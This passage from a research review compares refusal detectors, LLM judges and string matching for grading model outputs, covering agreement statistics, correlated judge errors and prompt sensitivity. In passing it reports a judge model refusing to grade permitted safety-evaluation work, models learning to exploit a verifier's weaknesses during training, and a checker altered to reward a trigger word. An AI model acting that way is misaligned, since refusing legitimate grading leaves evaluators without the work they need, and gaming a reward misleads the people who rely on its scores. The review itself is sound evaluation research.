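| Phrase list | 77.5% | 0.54 | 93.0% | 56.4% | 57 |
| *SORRY-Bench*'s trained judge | 90.0% | 0.80 | 87.0% | 92.6% | 100 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94.0% | 0.88 | 97.7% | 89.4% | 86 |

The phrase list was usually right when it found a match, with only four false positives. But it missed 41 refusals, most of them worded indirectly, so its estimated refusal rate was 28.5%, compared with 47% from the human labels.

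The trained judge's estimate of the refusal rate, 50%, was close only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed 7 refusals and labelled 13 of the 106 compliant replies as refusals. At the same error rate, a model that never refused would appear to refuse about 12% of the time. Quan and colleagues still chose it over the more accurate GPT-4o because they had about 20,000 outputs to grade and could run this judge cheaply on their own hardware.

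Phrase matching did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Three of them labelled every response, and all three agreed on 401. On those, phrase matching agreed with the humans 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80), and WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, agreed 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.93).

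Part of the difference between the two phrase-list results, 0.54 and 0.80, comes from the choice of responses. Joad and colleagues left out the 49 responses on which their annotators disagreed, while Quan and colleagues kept the 19 on which theirs disagreed. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even if the phrase list had been wrong on all 19, dropping them would have raised its agreement only from 77.5% to 85.6%.

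Another likely cause is the variety of models. Quan and colleagues sampled 32 models, while Joad and colleagues' experiments centre on three small open-weight ones. More varied models probably produce more varied refusals, so a fixed list misses more of them. This is an inference, since neither study varied the number of models while keeping the prompts and list the same.

Evidence on how models word their refusals makes it plausible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used GPT-5.5 to classify responses from 16 recent models, counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model. In a sample of 100 responses, the judge's labels for whether a model had complied matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.857. The models differed widely:

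- GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 4%. Anthropic's models showed a similar decline between early 2024 and early 2026.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role or its status as an AI in 68% of refusals. No other model did so in more than 10%.
- Implicit refusals, which never directly say that the model won't perform the request, ranged from 0% of refusals for Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode to 34% for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode.

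These differences could distort a comparison between model generations. GPT-5.3 failed to comply with 87.5% of the requests and GPT-4o with 78.5%, but a list of only apologies would find far more refusals from GPT-4o. Real lists include other phrases, which would reduce the error, but a list written for 2024 models may still need new phrases for 2026 models.

Some refusals contain no text. Li and colleagues found that providers' safety filters had blocked about 2% of the responses before the model could reply. A phrase list would find no refusal phrase in these empty outputs and count them as compliance unless the evaluator handled them separately.

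### Where judges and classifiers go wrong

Trained classifiers have trouble with many of the responses that human annotators disagree about. When Joad and colleagues added back the 49 disputed responses, using the majority label for each, WildGuard's agreement fell from 96.3% to 89.5%, so it matched the majority on only about a third of them. In one, a user asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs, and the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, but the annotators were split.

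*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a panel of three automatic graders that decided by majority vote. The panel matched the human majority on 45 of 50 responses (kappa 0.80). In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the response a refusal, while the human annotators had voted two to one that it was not. GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction in Quan and colleagues' test, where it missed ten refusals and wrongly labeled only two other responses as refusals.

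A grader's measured reliability depends heavily on the test set. WildGuard's kappa was 0.93 on the XSTest responses where all the annotators agreed, but 0.61 on *SORRY-Bench*, so validating a grader on one set of outputs is weak evidence that it will be reliable on another.

A judge can also refuse to grade. In the *SORRY-Bench* comparison, Llama 3 8B had a kappa of −0.51 when it had to reason before giving a verdict. It often declined to judge because of the unsafe request in the text, and the researchers counted these refusals as disagreement with the humans.

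Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, combined a phrase list with an LLM judge. They collected each model's most frequent refusal wordings, checked them by hand, and used them to label about 72% of the responses as refusals. An LLM then sorted the rest into refusal, partial refusal and compliance. This uses the phrase list's high precision and leaves the indirect refusals to the LLM. On 500 responses, the combined method's weighted F1, which combines precision and recall across the classes, was about 92.5% against each of two annotators.

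Their "partial refusal" class includes replies that do what the user asked but add a disclaimer. *SORRY-Bench* would count many of these as fulfilment, so refusal rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Judges that almost never reported compliance

Adding classes creates another risk, because a judge may rarely use one of them. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight LLM judges label the same outputs as refuse, evasive, comply or gibberish, all under one instruction. An evasive reply neither refuses nor gives harmful detail. The reference judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a majority vote over three calls. These are the labels for 900 replies that Gemma 3 12B wrote to harmful requests.

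| Judge | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish | Kappa with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 | 0.670 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 | 0.747 |
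| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 | 0.738 |

As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B never used the label "comply", yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the replies. Of the 128 replies that the reference judge called compliant, it labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. An evaluator who relied on it would report that the tested model never complied with a harmful request. The reference judge put the compliance rate at 14.2%, and Claude Opus 5 put it at 19.9%. Human labels on a small sample, weighted to represent all 900 replies, gave a rate of 28.2%, so the reference judge's estimate may be too low.

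The failure doesn't show in the agreement figure because most of the replies were refusals. A program that labelled every reply "refuse" would agree with the reference judge 71.6% of the time. A judge could mislabel all 128 compliant replies and still reach 85.8% agreement if it labelled the rest correctly.

Llama 3.1 8B's kappa of 0.451 suggests a problem, but it doesn't show which class the judge misses. Kappa can also be low because one class is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas near zero for judges with high raw agreement with humans. Violations were so rare that a few disagreements about them pulled kappa down.

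Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem either. When Bin Safi ran the three smallest judges three times with random sampling and took the majority vote, each judge's count of "comply" labels changed by at most three.

Bin Safi attributes the failure to the judges' reliance on style. The instruction told the judge to look at substance but described evasive replies partly by surface features, such as disclaimers and educational overviews. The small judges seem to have responded to those features even when the reply contained the requested content. Bin Safi did not test this explanation by changing the judge instruction.

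Size alone doesn't explain the failure. The smaller gpt-oss model labelled slightly more replies as compliant than the larger one did. A 7B Mistral model that Bin Safi tested separately recognised none of the 128 compliant replies, whereas *SORRY-Bench*'s judge, an earlier version of the same model, agreed well with humans. That judge had been trained on human labels to choose between only two classes.

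Counting the labels in each class exposes the failure without any human labelling. Even with one judge, 180 "evasive" labels and zero "comply" labels are a reason to read some of the replies labelled evasive. With several judges, Bin Safi proposes flagging a judge that uses a class no more than a third as often as another judge does, provided the other judge assigns that class to at least 10% of the outputs.

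A revised version of the rule compares each judge with the one that used the class second most often, so that one judge that overuses a label can't make the others seem to underuse it. It also ignores any judge that agrees with the reference no more often than a program that always picks the most common class. In the table, the second-highest "comply" count is 164, and a third of that is about 55, so the rule flags Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, but not Llama 3.3 70B, which has 67.

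The counts also show why the absence of a refusal is a poor measure of compliance. The reference judge labelled 256 replies as non-refusals, but only 128 as compliant. If an evaluator counted every non-refusal as compliant, as phrase-list grading does, the reported compliance rate would be twice the judge's, even with a perfect refusal detector.

The count check can't detect errors that cancel out, such as those of Quan and colleagues' trained judge, which reported 100 refusals instead of 94 but mislabelled 20 responses. The check also needs at least one judge that uses the class. If Bin Safi had compared only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the check would have flagged neither, because both assigned "comply" to far fewer than 10% of the replies.

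## When do LLM judges make worse errors than string matching?

An LLM judge makes worse errors than string matching when it passes wrong answers that a fixed rule would reject. This seems rare when a strong judge compares a short factual answer with a correct reference. It is common when the judge is weak, or when it has no correct reference and can't work out the answer itself.

### Short factual answers

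*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested how well 13 language models recall facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each reply with a reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect, partially correct or, if the reply made no attempt or the judge couldn't verify it, "other". To check whether the choice of judge mattered, GPT-5 also graded 4,160 of the replies, and it gave the same label as Gemini to 98.2% of them.

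When Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed, it was usually about a reply that exact match would fail. One model was asked how many iPhone 11s had sold by March 2022 and answered "Approximately 160 million units", while the reference was "159.2 million". Gemini accepted this and GPT-5 rejected it. Another reply was "Kasur" where the reference was "Kasur District", and Gemini graded it "correct" and GPT-5 "partially correct". The researchers thought Gemini was right in most of these disagreements, though they had tuned the judge instruction on Gemini.

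Agreement of 98.2% doesn't mean that either judge is 98.2% accurate. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two possible verdicts and that both judges have the same error rate p. If r is the correlation between their errors, then:

disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r)

When two judges disagree 1.8% of the time, each is wrong 0.9% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but 10% of the time if r = 0.9.

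### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

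A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with r = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same r could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. As a result, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, but an evaluator needs correct labels to know which judge is best.

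People often disagree about these sentence pairs, and Kohli accepts that the majority label is not always correct, so nine judges who reject it may have a point. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, whose pairs of replies have a settled better answer, they were worth 1.99, even though the panel got 92.7% of the pairs right.

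None of these tasks involves grading an answer against a reference, so the correlation in Calderon and colleagues' test could be quite different. If it matched RewardBench's 0.44, each of their judges would make errors about 1.6% of the time, which is still very low.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to reduce shared errors much. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same pattern on RewardBench, where errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and at 0.40 between Gemini judges. Between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. The open-weight judges made more errors, but mostly different ones, so one of them may be more useful as a second opinion than another frontier model.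 The experiment doesn't identify why the frontier judges' errors correlate.

### Leniency in mathematics

Many LLM judges pass wrong mathematical answers, which rule-based checkers rarely do. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for one grader of each type on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and credit them to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns show the scores that two hypothetical models would receive at those error rates.

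| Grader | False negative rate | False positive rate | Score if true accuracy is 40% | Score if true accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 35.8% | 71.7% |
| LLM verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% | 53.7% | 73.8% |

The LLM verifier has higher false positive and false negative rates than the rules, but its score for the stronger model is closer to the true accuracy because the two kinds of error partly cancel. They would cancel completely at a true accuracy of about 67%. The verifier's errors are easier to see in the gap between the two models, which shrinks from a true 40 points to 36 under the rules and to 20 under the verifier.

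Gupta and Joshi call the second grader "an LLM verifier" and don't name the model. Cai and colleagues' own method uses a "lightweight" LLM to recheck answers that the rules rejected, so the figures may describe a small model and are poor evidence about a frontier judge.

Rechecking rejected answers with this verifier would recover some correct ones but make grading worse overall. The rules reject every wrong answer, so all of them would reach the verifier, which passes a third. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, the false negative rate would drop from 10.4% to about 2%, but the false positive rate would rise from zero to 33.6%. Youden's J, the fraction of the true gap between models that remains in their graded scores, would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. Rechecking would raise J only if the verifier's false positive rate were below about 9%.

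Better verifiers can be worth using. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers raised the share of correct answers accepted on the Skywork-OR1 problems from 84% to 92%. Not all verifiers are lenient, either. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which passed only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

LLM judges are more often too lenient, though, and not only in mathematics. A weak judge that checked science answers against a list of criteria had a false positive rate of 19.8% and a false negative rate of 4.4%, measured against a panel of frontier models. Some judges can even be led to pass empty or meaningless outputs.

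### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLM judges grade answers to questions that the judges can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators checked each response and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

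Five of the six models then served as judges. These models had already answered the questions, so the researchers knew which ones each judge could answer correctly. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels when it graded single responses with no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

| Judge | Could answer: none | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Couldn't answer: none | Couldn't answer: own | Couldn't answer: human |
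|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges performed close to chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A human-written reference raised GPT-4o's score from 0.16 to 0.81. Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference did better than GPT-4o without one, so a good reference helped more here than a much stronger judge.

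Using their own answers as references helped the judges little on these questions, and sometimes did harm. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest, compared with 0.30 on the rest when it had no reference. This makes sense because a judge that trusts its own wrong answer will reject correct responses and accept any that share its mistake. Shared mistakes are common. Kohli cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

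The judges were also more likely to pass wrong responses they had written themselves, especially without a human reference. Inspect by default uses the tested model as its own judge, so an evaluator who keeps this default should be particularly careful to supply a correct reference.

Krumdick and colleagues also compared the judges with simpler graders, including word-overlap scores such as ROUGE. When given a human reference, even the worst judge beat all the simpler graders. Without one, some judges did no better than word-overlap scores, which were computed against the human reference.

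The reference given to an LLM judge has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong, mostly because the judges rejected correct responses. In a few cases, a judge detected that the reference was wrong and overruled it, which string matching can never do.

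Faulty references are also a problem in practice. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they needed and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Current judges can answer many questions that GPT-4o couldn't, but evaluators also use them to grade stronger models on harder questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhou and colleagues of a verifier that had no reference answer. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A rule-based checker also rejects more correct answers as models improve, but persuasive arguments for wrong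 answers don't affect it.

### Returning to exact match

Even a judge with the right reference can be far too lenient. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied how well ten open-weight models can tell whether their own answers are correct, in six languages (*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*). To establish which answers were correct, they first used M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge that rates replies from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as correct. They also rated a sample of the responses by hand, without seeing the judge's scores.

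On MMMLU, a translated version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, the judge passed 66.0% of sampled responses, while human reviewers passed 37.9%. The judge accepted nearly half of the responses the reviewers had failed, including 55 in which the model had picked the wrong option. A program that compared option letters agreed with the reviewers about the chosen option 98.1% of the time, so the researchers switched to exact match for this test.

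Exact match was also lenient. The models had to give a short explanation with each letter, and exact match passed responses with the right letter even when the reviewers failed them for a wrong explanation. It still agreed with the reviewers on 85.6% of responses, compared with 69.3% for the judge.

Using the judge would have changed one of the study's findings. Under exact match, accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones, but under the judge the gap was only 3.8 points. The judge was probably more lenient on the Hindi questions. Its error rates on the sample imply a J of about 0.49, which would shrink the gap only to roughly 10 points if the rates were the same in both languages. The exact-match gap may itself be somewhat too large, because some translated questions had corrupted options and exact match counts the resulting mistakes against the model.

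On the two free-text benchmarks, the same judge was slightly too strict, passing 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points fewer responses than the reviewers did. Checking the judge on only one type of question would therefore have been misleading about the other.

These results seem to contradict those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose trained grader and larger judges easily beat string matching on multiple choice. The prompts explain part of the difference. Yeom and colleagues asked for the option letter at the start of the reply, and their program found one in 98.5% of responses, which left few parse failures for a judge to repair. The type of judge probably matters too. M-Prometheus gives quality scores, as does JudgeLM, which also did badly in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' test.

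### Which error costs more

Whether false positives or false negatives distort a benchmark score more depends on how accurate the tested model is. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time loses nine points to false negatives and gains one from false positives. A model that is right 10% of the time loses one point and gains nine. Strict string matching therefore distorts scores most on benchmarks that models have nearly solved, and lenient LLM judges distort them most on very hard ones.

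If people will rely on the individual answers, as with medical or financial advice, a false positive is usually worse than a false negative, because it hides a mistake that someone may act on. It is also harder to find. At the MATH-500 error rates, if 800 of 1,000 outputs were correct, the rule-based checker would reject 283 outputs, and a person who read those would find all 83 of its errors. The LLM verifier would accept 738, and a person would have to read all of them to find the 67 that were wrong.

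False positives are also the greater danger when developers use the grader to reward a model during training. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, found that the effect of random grading errors depends on J. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the result, the model learns more slowly while J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. In the code-generation experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, a model trained with error-free grading scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

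More training may not make up for a poor grader. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes adding both kinds of error to the rewards of two small Qwen models learning to solve word problems. Even with much more computing power, they remained less accurate than models trained on clean rewards.

The worst errors are false positives that the model can learn to cause. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues altered a checker to reward any answer containing a certain word. The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. LLM judges can have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but a fine-tuned one could be exploited in training, and its rewards eventually diverged from correctness.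 Models also learn to avoid a rule-based checker's false negatives, but the result is often harmless. For example, some learned to put their answers in a LaTeX box because Math-Verify was more likely to accept them.

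## Why do the two graders agree less when the task prompt is paraphrased?

String matching and an LLM judge agree less after a paraphrase because the new wording usually changes the layout and style of the replies more than their content. Evaluators write the string matcher's extraction rules for the replies to one particular prompt. When the layout changes, the rules miss more correct answers, while a judge that grades by meaning gives nearly the same verdicts. Agreement can therefore fall even if the tested model is right just as often.

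In the shirt example, the prompt told the model to finish with "Final answer: X". A paraphrase might say "finish by giving X as your final answer", and the model might then write "So 2 is my final answer." A program that looks for "Final answer:" could not parse this reply, but a judge would pass it.

Prompt sensitivity is the amount by which a model's measured score changes when someone rewords the task prompt. The change can therefore be real, because the model gives different answers, or only apparent, because the model gives the same answers in a form that the grader marks incorrectly. Both happen, and a single score isn't enough to tell them apart.

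### The same categories in broken JSON

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) give the clearest evidence that layout can change while content stays the same, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They had eight open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into the categories World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and give the category, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases copied from the item.

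The researchers wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each of the four prompts three times on every model. They measured how often a program could extract valid JSON from the reply, and how often a paraphrase led to the same category as the base prompt. For the second measure, they accepted a category they could identify anywhere in the output, so broken JSON didn't count as a change of category.

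| Tested model | JSON extracted: base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same category as base (range over paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 91–95% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |
| Falcon3 7B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 95–96% |
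| Hermes 3 8B | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 90–96% |
| LFM2 8B | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 93–94% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |

If an evaluator parsed the JSON and counted unreadable replies as wrong, Llama-3 could score at most 94.7% with the base prompt and 14.8% with the first paraphrase. Yet it chose the same category under both prompts for 82.7% of the items. The pattern is even clearer for Qwen2.5, whose categories hardly changed under the two paraphrases that made its JSON unreadable. About 97% of Mistral's replies were readable JSON under every prompt. In 20 of the 24 comparisons between the base prompt and a paraphrase, the categories matched for more than 90% of the items.

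Random variation doesn't explain the large drops. When given the base prompt three times, Qwen2.5 produced extractable JSON on all three runs for 98.4% of items, and Llama-3 did so for 89.8%. Olmo-3, however, gave a stable category for only 34% of items even when the prompt stayed the same, so its low agreement across wordings is weak evidence of an effect from paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing raised the JSON rate in 12 cases in the table and lowered it in 12, but six of the falls were larger than 10 points and only one of the rises was. Seven of the eight models started above 94%, so their rates could fall much further than they could rise. I think this is the main reason that paraphrasing tends to lower the graders' agreement. Evaluators keep a combination of prompt and extraction rule that works, so changing the prompt is more likely to do serious harm than serious good. The base prompt suited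 Olmo-3 badly, however, and one paraphrase raised its JSON rate by 50 points.

Maiti and Chowdhury limited replies to 150 tokens, which may have confounded the experiment. All four prompts forbade any text besides the JSON, but for every model and prompt, at most 15.4% of the replies complied. If a paraphrase led a model to write a longer introduction, the limit could have cut off the JSON before its closing bracket. The researchers don't report how many replies reached the limit, and a higher limit might eliminate some of the failures.

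The limit can't explain the failure they print in full, though. With the first paraphrase, Qwen2.5 wrote the three key phrases one after another without the square brackets that JSON requires around a list. The wording of the prompts may be the reason. The base prompt specifies that the key phrases "must be a list of exactly three items", and the second paraphrase also specifies a list. The first and third specify only three distinct substrings, and Qwen2.5 produced broken JSON with both. But those two also leave out the word "valid" before "JSON", so the missing word "list" may not be the cause. It also can't explain why Llama-3 failed on the first and second paraphrases instead. Still, a paraphrase that looks harmless can drop a detail the format depends on, so some of a model's apparent fragility may come from a slightly less complete instruction.

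Maiti and Chowdhury's results show that layout can break down while content stays mostly the same. They report how stable the categories were, but not how often the categories were correct. They did not use an LLM judge, so it is an inference that a judge would have kept its verdicts, though a reasonable one when the judge only has to read a category name.

Switching models can have the same effect as switching prompts. In *PromptPort* (2026), a study of extracting camera and lens details as JSON from 37,346 examples, Qwen-7B scored 0.421 on its raw output and 0.588 when the score reflected meaning, while Gemma-9B scored 0.685 and 0.745. Format therefore accounted for about 0.11 of the 0.26 gap between the two models' raw scores. Across all the models, most of the variation remained after scoring for meaning, with scores spanning a range of 0.499, compared with 0.569 on raw output.

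### How far agreement can fall when no answer changes

An example shows how much a change of layout can matter. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under both the original prompt and a paraphrase. The judge passes 98% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. String matching never passes a wrong answer. It passes 95% of correct answers under the original prompt but only 60% under the paraphrase, because the layout has changed. Suppose also that, given whether an answer is correct, the two graders make mistakes independently.

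The graders agree when both pass an answer or both reject it. For correct answers, the agreement rate is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two rejection rates. For wrong answers, string matching always rejects, so the graders agree whenever the judge also rejects, which is 96% of the time.

original wording: 0.8 × (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05) + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.938

paraphrase: 0.8 × (0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40) + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.669

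Agreement falls from 94% to 67%. To get kappa, we also need chance agreement. The judge passes 79.2% of all outputs under either wording, while string matching passes 76% and then 48%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.652 and then 0.488, which gives:

original wording: kappa = (0.938 − 0.652) / (1 − 0.652) = 0.82

paraphrase: kappa = (0.669 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.35

The graders' kappa has fallen from a value usually read as close agreement to one usually read as poor agreement, although the same answers are correct and the judge's error rates have not changed.

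The assumption that the graders' mistakes are unrelated matters little here. If string matching also rejected every correct answer that the judge rejected, agreement would fall from 97% to 69% instead.

The tested model's accuracy matters much more. In this example, every 10-point drop in the share of correct answers that string matching accepts lowers agreement by about 7.7 points. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the same drop lowers agreement by 1.9 points, because there are fewer correct answers for string matching to reject. A paraphrase that disrupts the layout therefore lowers agreement most on strong models and easy benchmarks.

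The last column below, by contrast, shows a paraphrase that makes the model worse. The layout stays the same, but the share of correct answers drops from 80% to 50%.

| | Original wording | Only the layout changes | The answers get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Correct answers that string matching accepts | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| String-matching score | 76% | 48% | 47.5% |
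| Judge's score | 79% | 79% | 51% |
| Agreement between graders | 94% | 67% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

String matching gives almost the same score in the last two columns. An evaluator who used it alone would see a drop of 28 points and couldn't tell whether the model had lost ability or changed its punctuation. The judge's score distinguishes the two cases, and so does the agreement between the graders, which hardly changes when the answers get worse.

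A judge that became more lenient under the paraphrase could also produce numbers like those in the middle column, so someone still has to read some of the outputs that only the judge passed. In the example, the paraphrase would raise the number of these from 47 to 322 per 1,000 outputs, and 314 of the 322 would be correct.

Neither grader's overall score shows changes that cancel out. If a paraphrase makes the model fail 50 questions it used to get right and solve 50 it used to get wrong, both scores and the agreement between graders can stay the same. Detecting these changes requires comparing the results question by question.

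### Twelve templates and two kinds of scoring

Much of the early evidence for high prompt sensitivity came from strict, rule-based scoring. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. Scores and rankings changed so much that they thought very few conclusions could be drawn from evaluations with a single instruction. In one task, a model had to produce a word without a given letter, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 65% when the instruction ended in a colon instead of a full stop. That task had its own scoring script. For the tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, the researchers required an exact string match, which they called somewhat strict but fair.

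Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered questions from six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored each benchmark both with rule-based methods and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply.

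They measured stability by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 templates and by whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. For the second measure, they averaged the Spearman rank correlation between pairs of templates. A value of 1 means that every template gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are uncorrelated on average. The table shows these rank correlations, and each row uses the same models for both methods.

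| Benchmark | Rule-based method | Models ranked | Rule-based | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | log-likelihood | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | log-likelihood | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | log-likelihood | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | word overlap | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | extraction and symbolic comparison | 7 | 0.959 | 0.965 |

On the sixth benchmark, the factual-question set SimpleQA, only the judge could score the replies, and the correlation was 0.81.

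The judge gave steadier rankings than the rule-based method on every benchmark, and much steadier ones on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. Individual scores were steadier too. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy under the rule-based method ranged from 25%, which is chance level, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge.

But the rule-based method on those three benchmarks was log-likelihood scoring rather than string matching, so it didn't use the model's reply. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model assigns to each answer option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This can go wrong for a similar reason to string matching. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates required a set form of words, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction starts its reply with "I",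 so the probabilities of the bare option labels at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would pick.

Log-likelihoods also depend on how the options are phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes giving each option the score of its most probable paraphrase. In four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, which suggests part of the gap came from phrasing. Every option has to be paraphrased, because paraphrasing only the correct one inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

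The large gains on multiple choice are therefore a good argument against log-likelihood scoring, but they don't show how a regex that looks for "Answer: B" would be affected. The other two rows are closer to string matching, but they support different conclusions.

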